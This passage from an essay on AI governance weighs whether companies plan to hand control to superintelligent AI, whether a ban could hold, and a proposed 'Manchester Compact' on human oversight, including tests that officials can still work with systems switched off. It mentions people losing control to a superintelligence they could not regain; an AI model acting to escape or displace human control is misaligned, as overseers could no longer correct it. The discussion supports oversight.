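Mowshowitz replies more broadly that nobody has a workable plan. Amodei has denied favouring handover, and Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has disowned the consensus that Ball describes. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #197* that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He thinks most AI companies know that handover is unwanted, have nothing better to offer and hope to work something out later with the help of wiser AIs. He believes that every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence,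 is worse or too unstable to last.

He seems right that wanting to stay in control does not keep people in control. But a ban on building superintelligence would also have to last, and it would face the problems that Alexander raises about a long pause, including hidden chips, failing treaties and cheaper technology. Its main advantage is that a government could respond if the ban failed. If inspectors found a secret data centre, they could try to close it before it produced a superintelligence, whereas people who had lost control to one might be unable to regain it.

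Both a ban and a limit would need countries to cooperate. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Such an agreement could reduce the pressure on each country to give up human review because others had. Some people in the industry might welcome it. Teslo has said some of those she met in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

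The compact would have to define human control as more than formal approval, because a minister could approve a thousand recommendations a day without reading them. Inspectors could check how often officials had rejected a system's advice, and have the officials switch the system off for a month to see whether they could still pay pensions and issue flood warnings.
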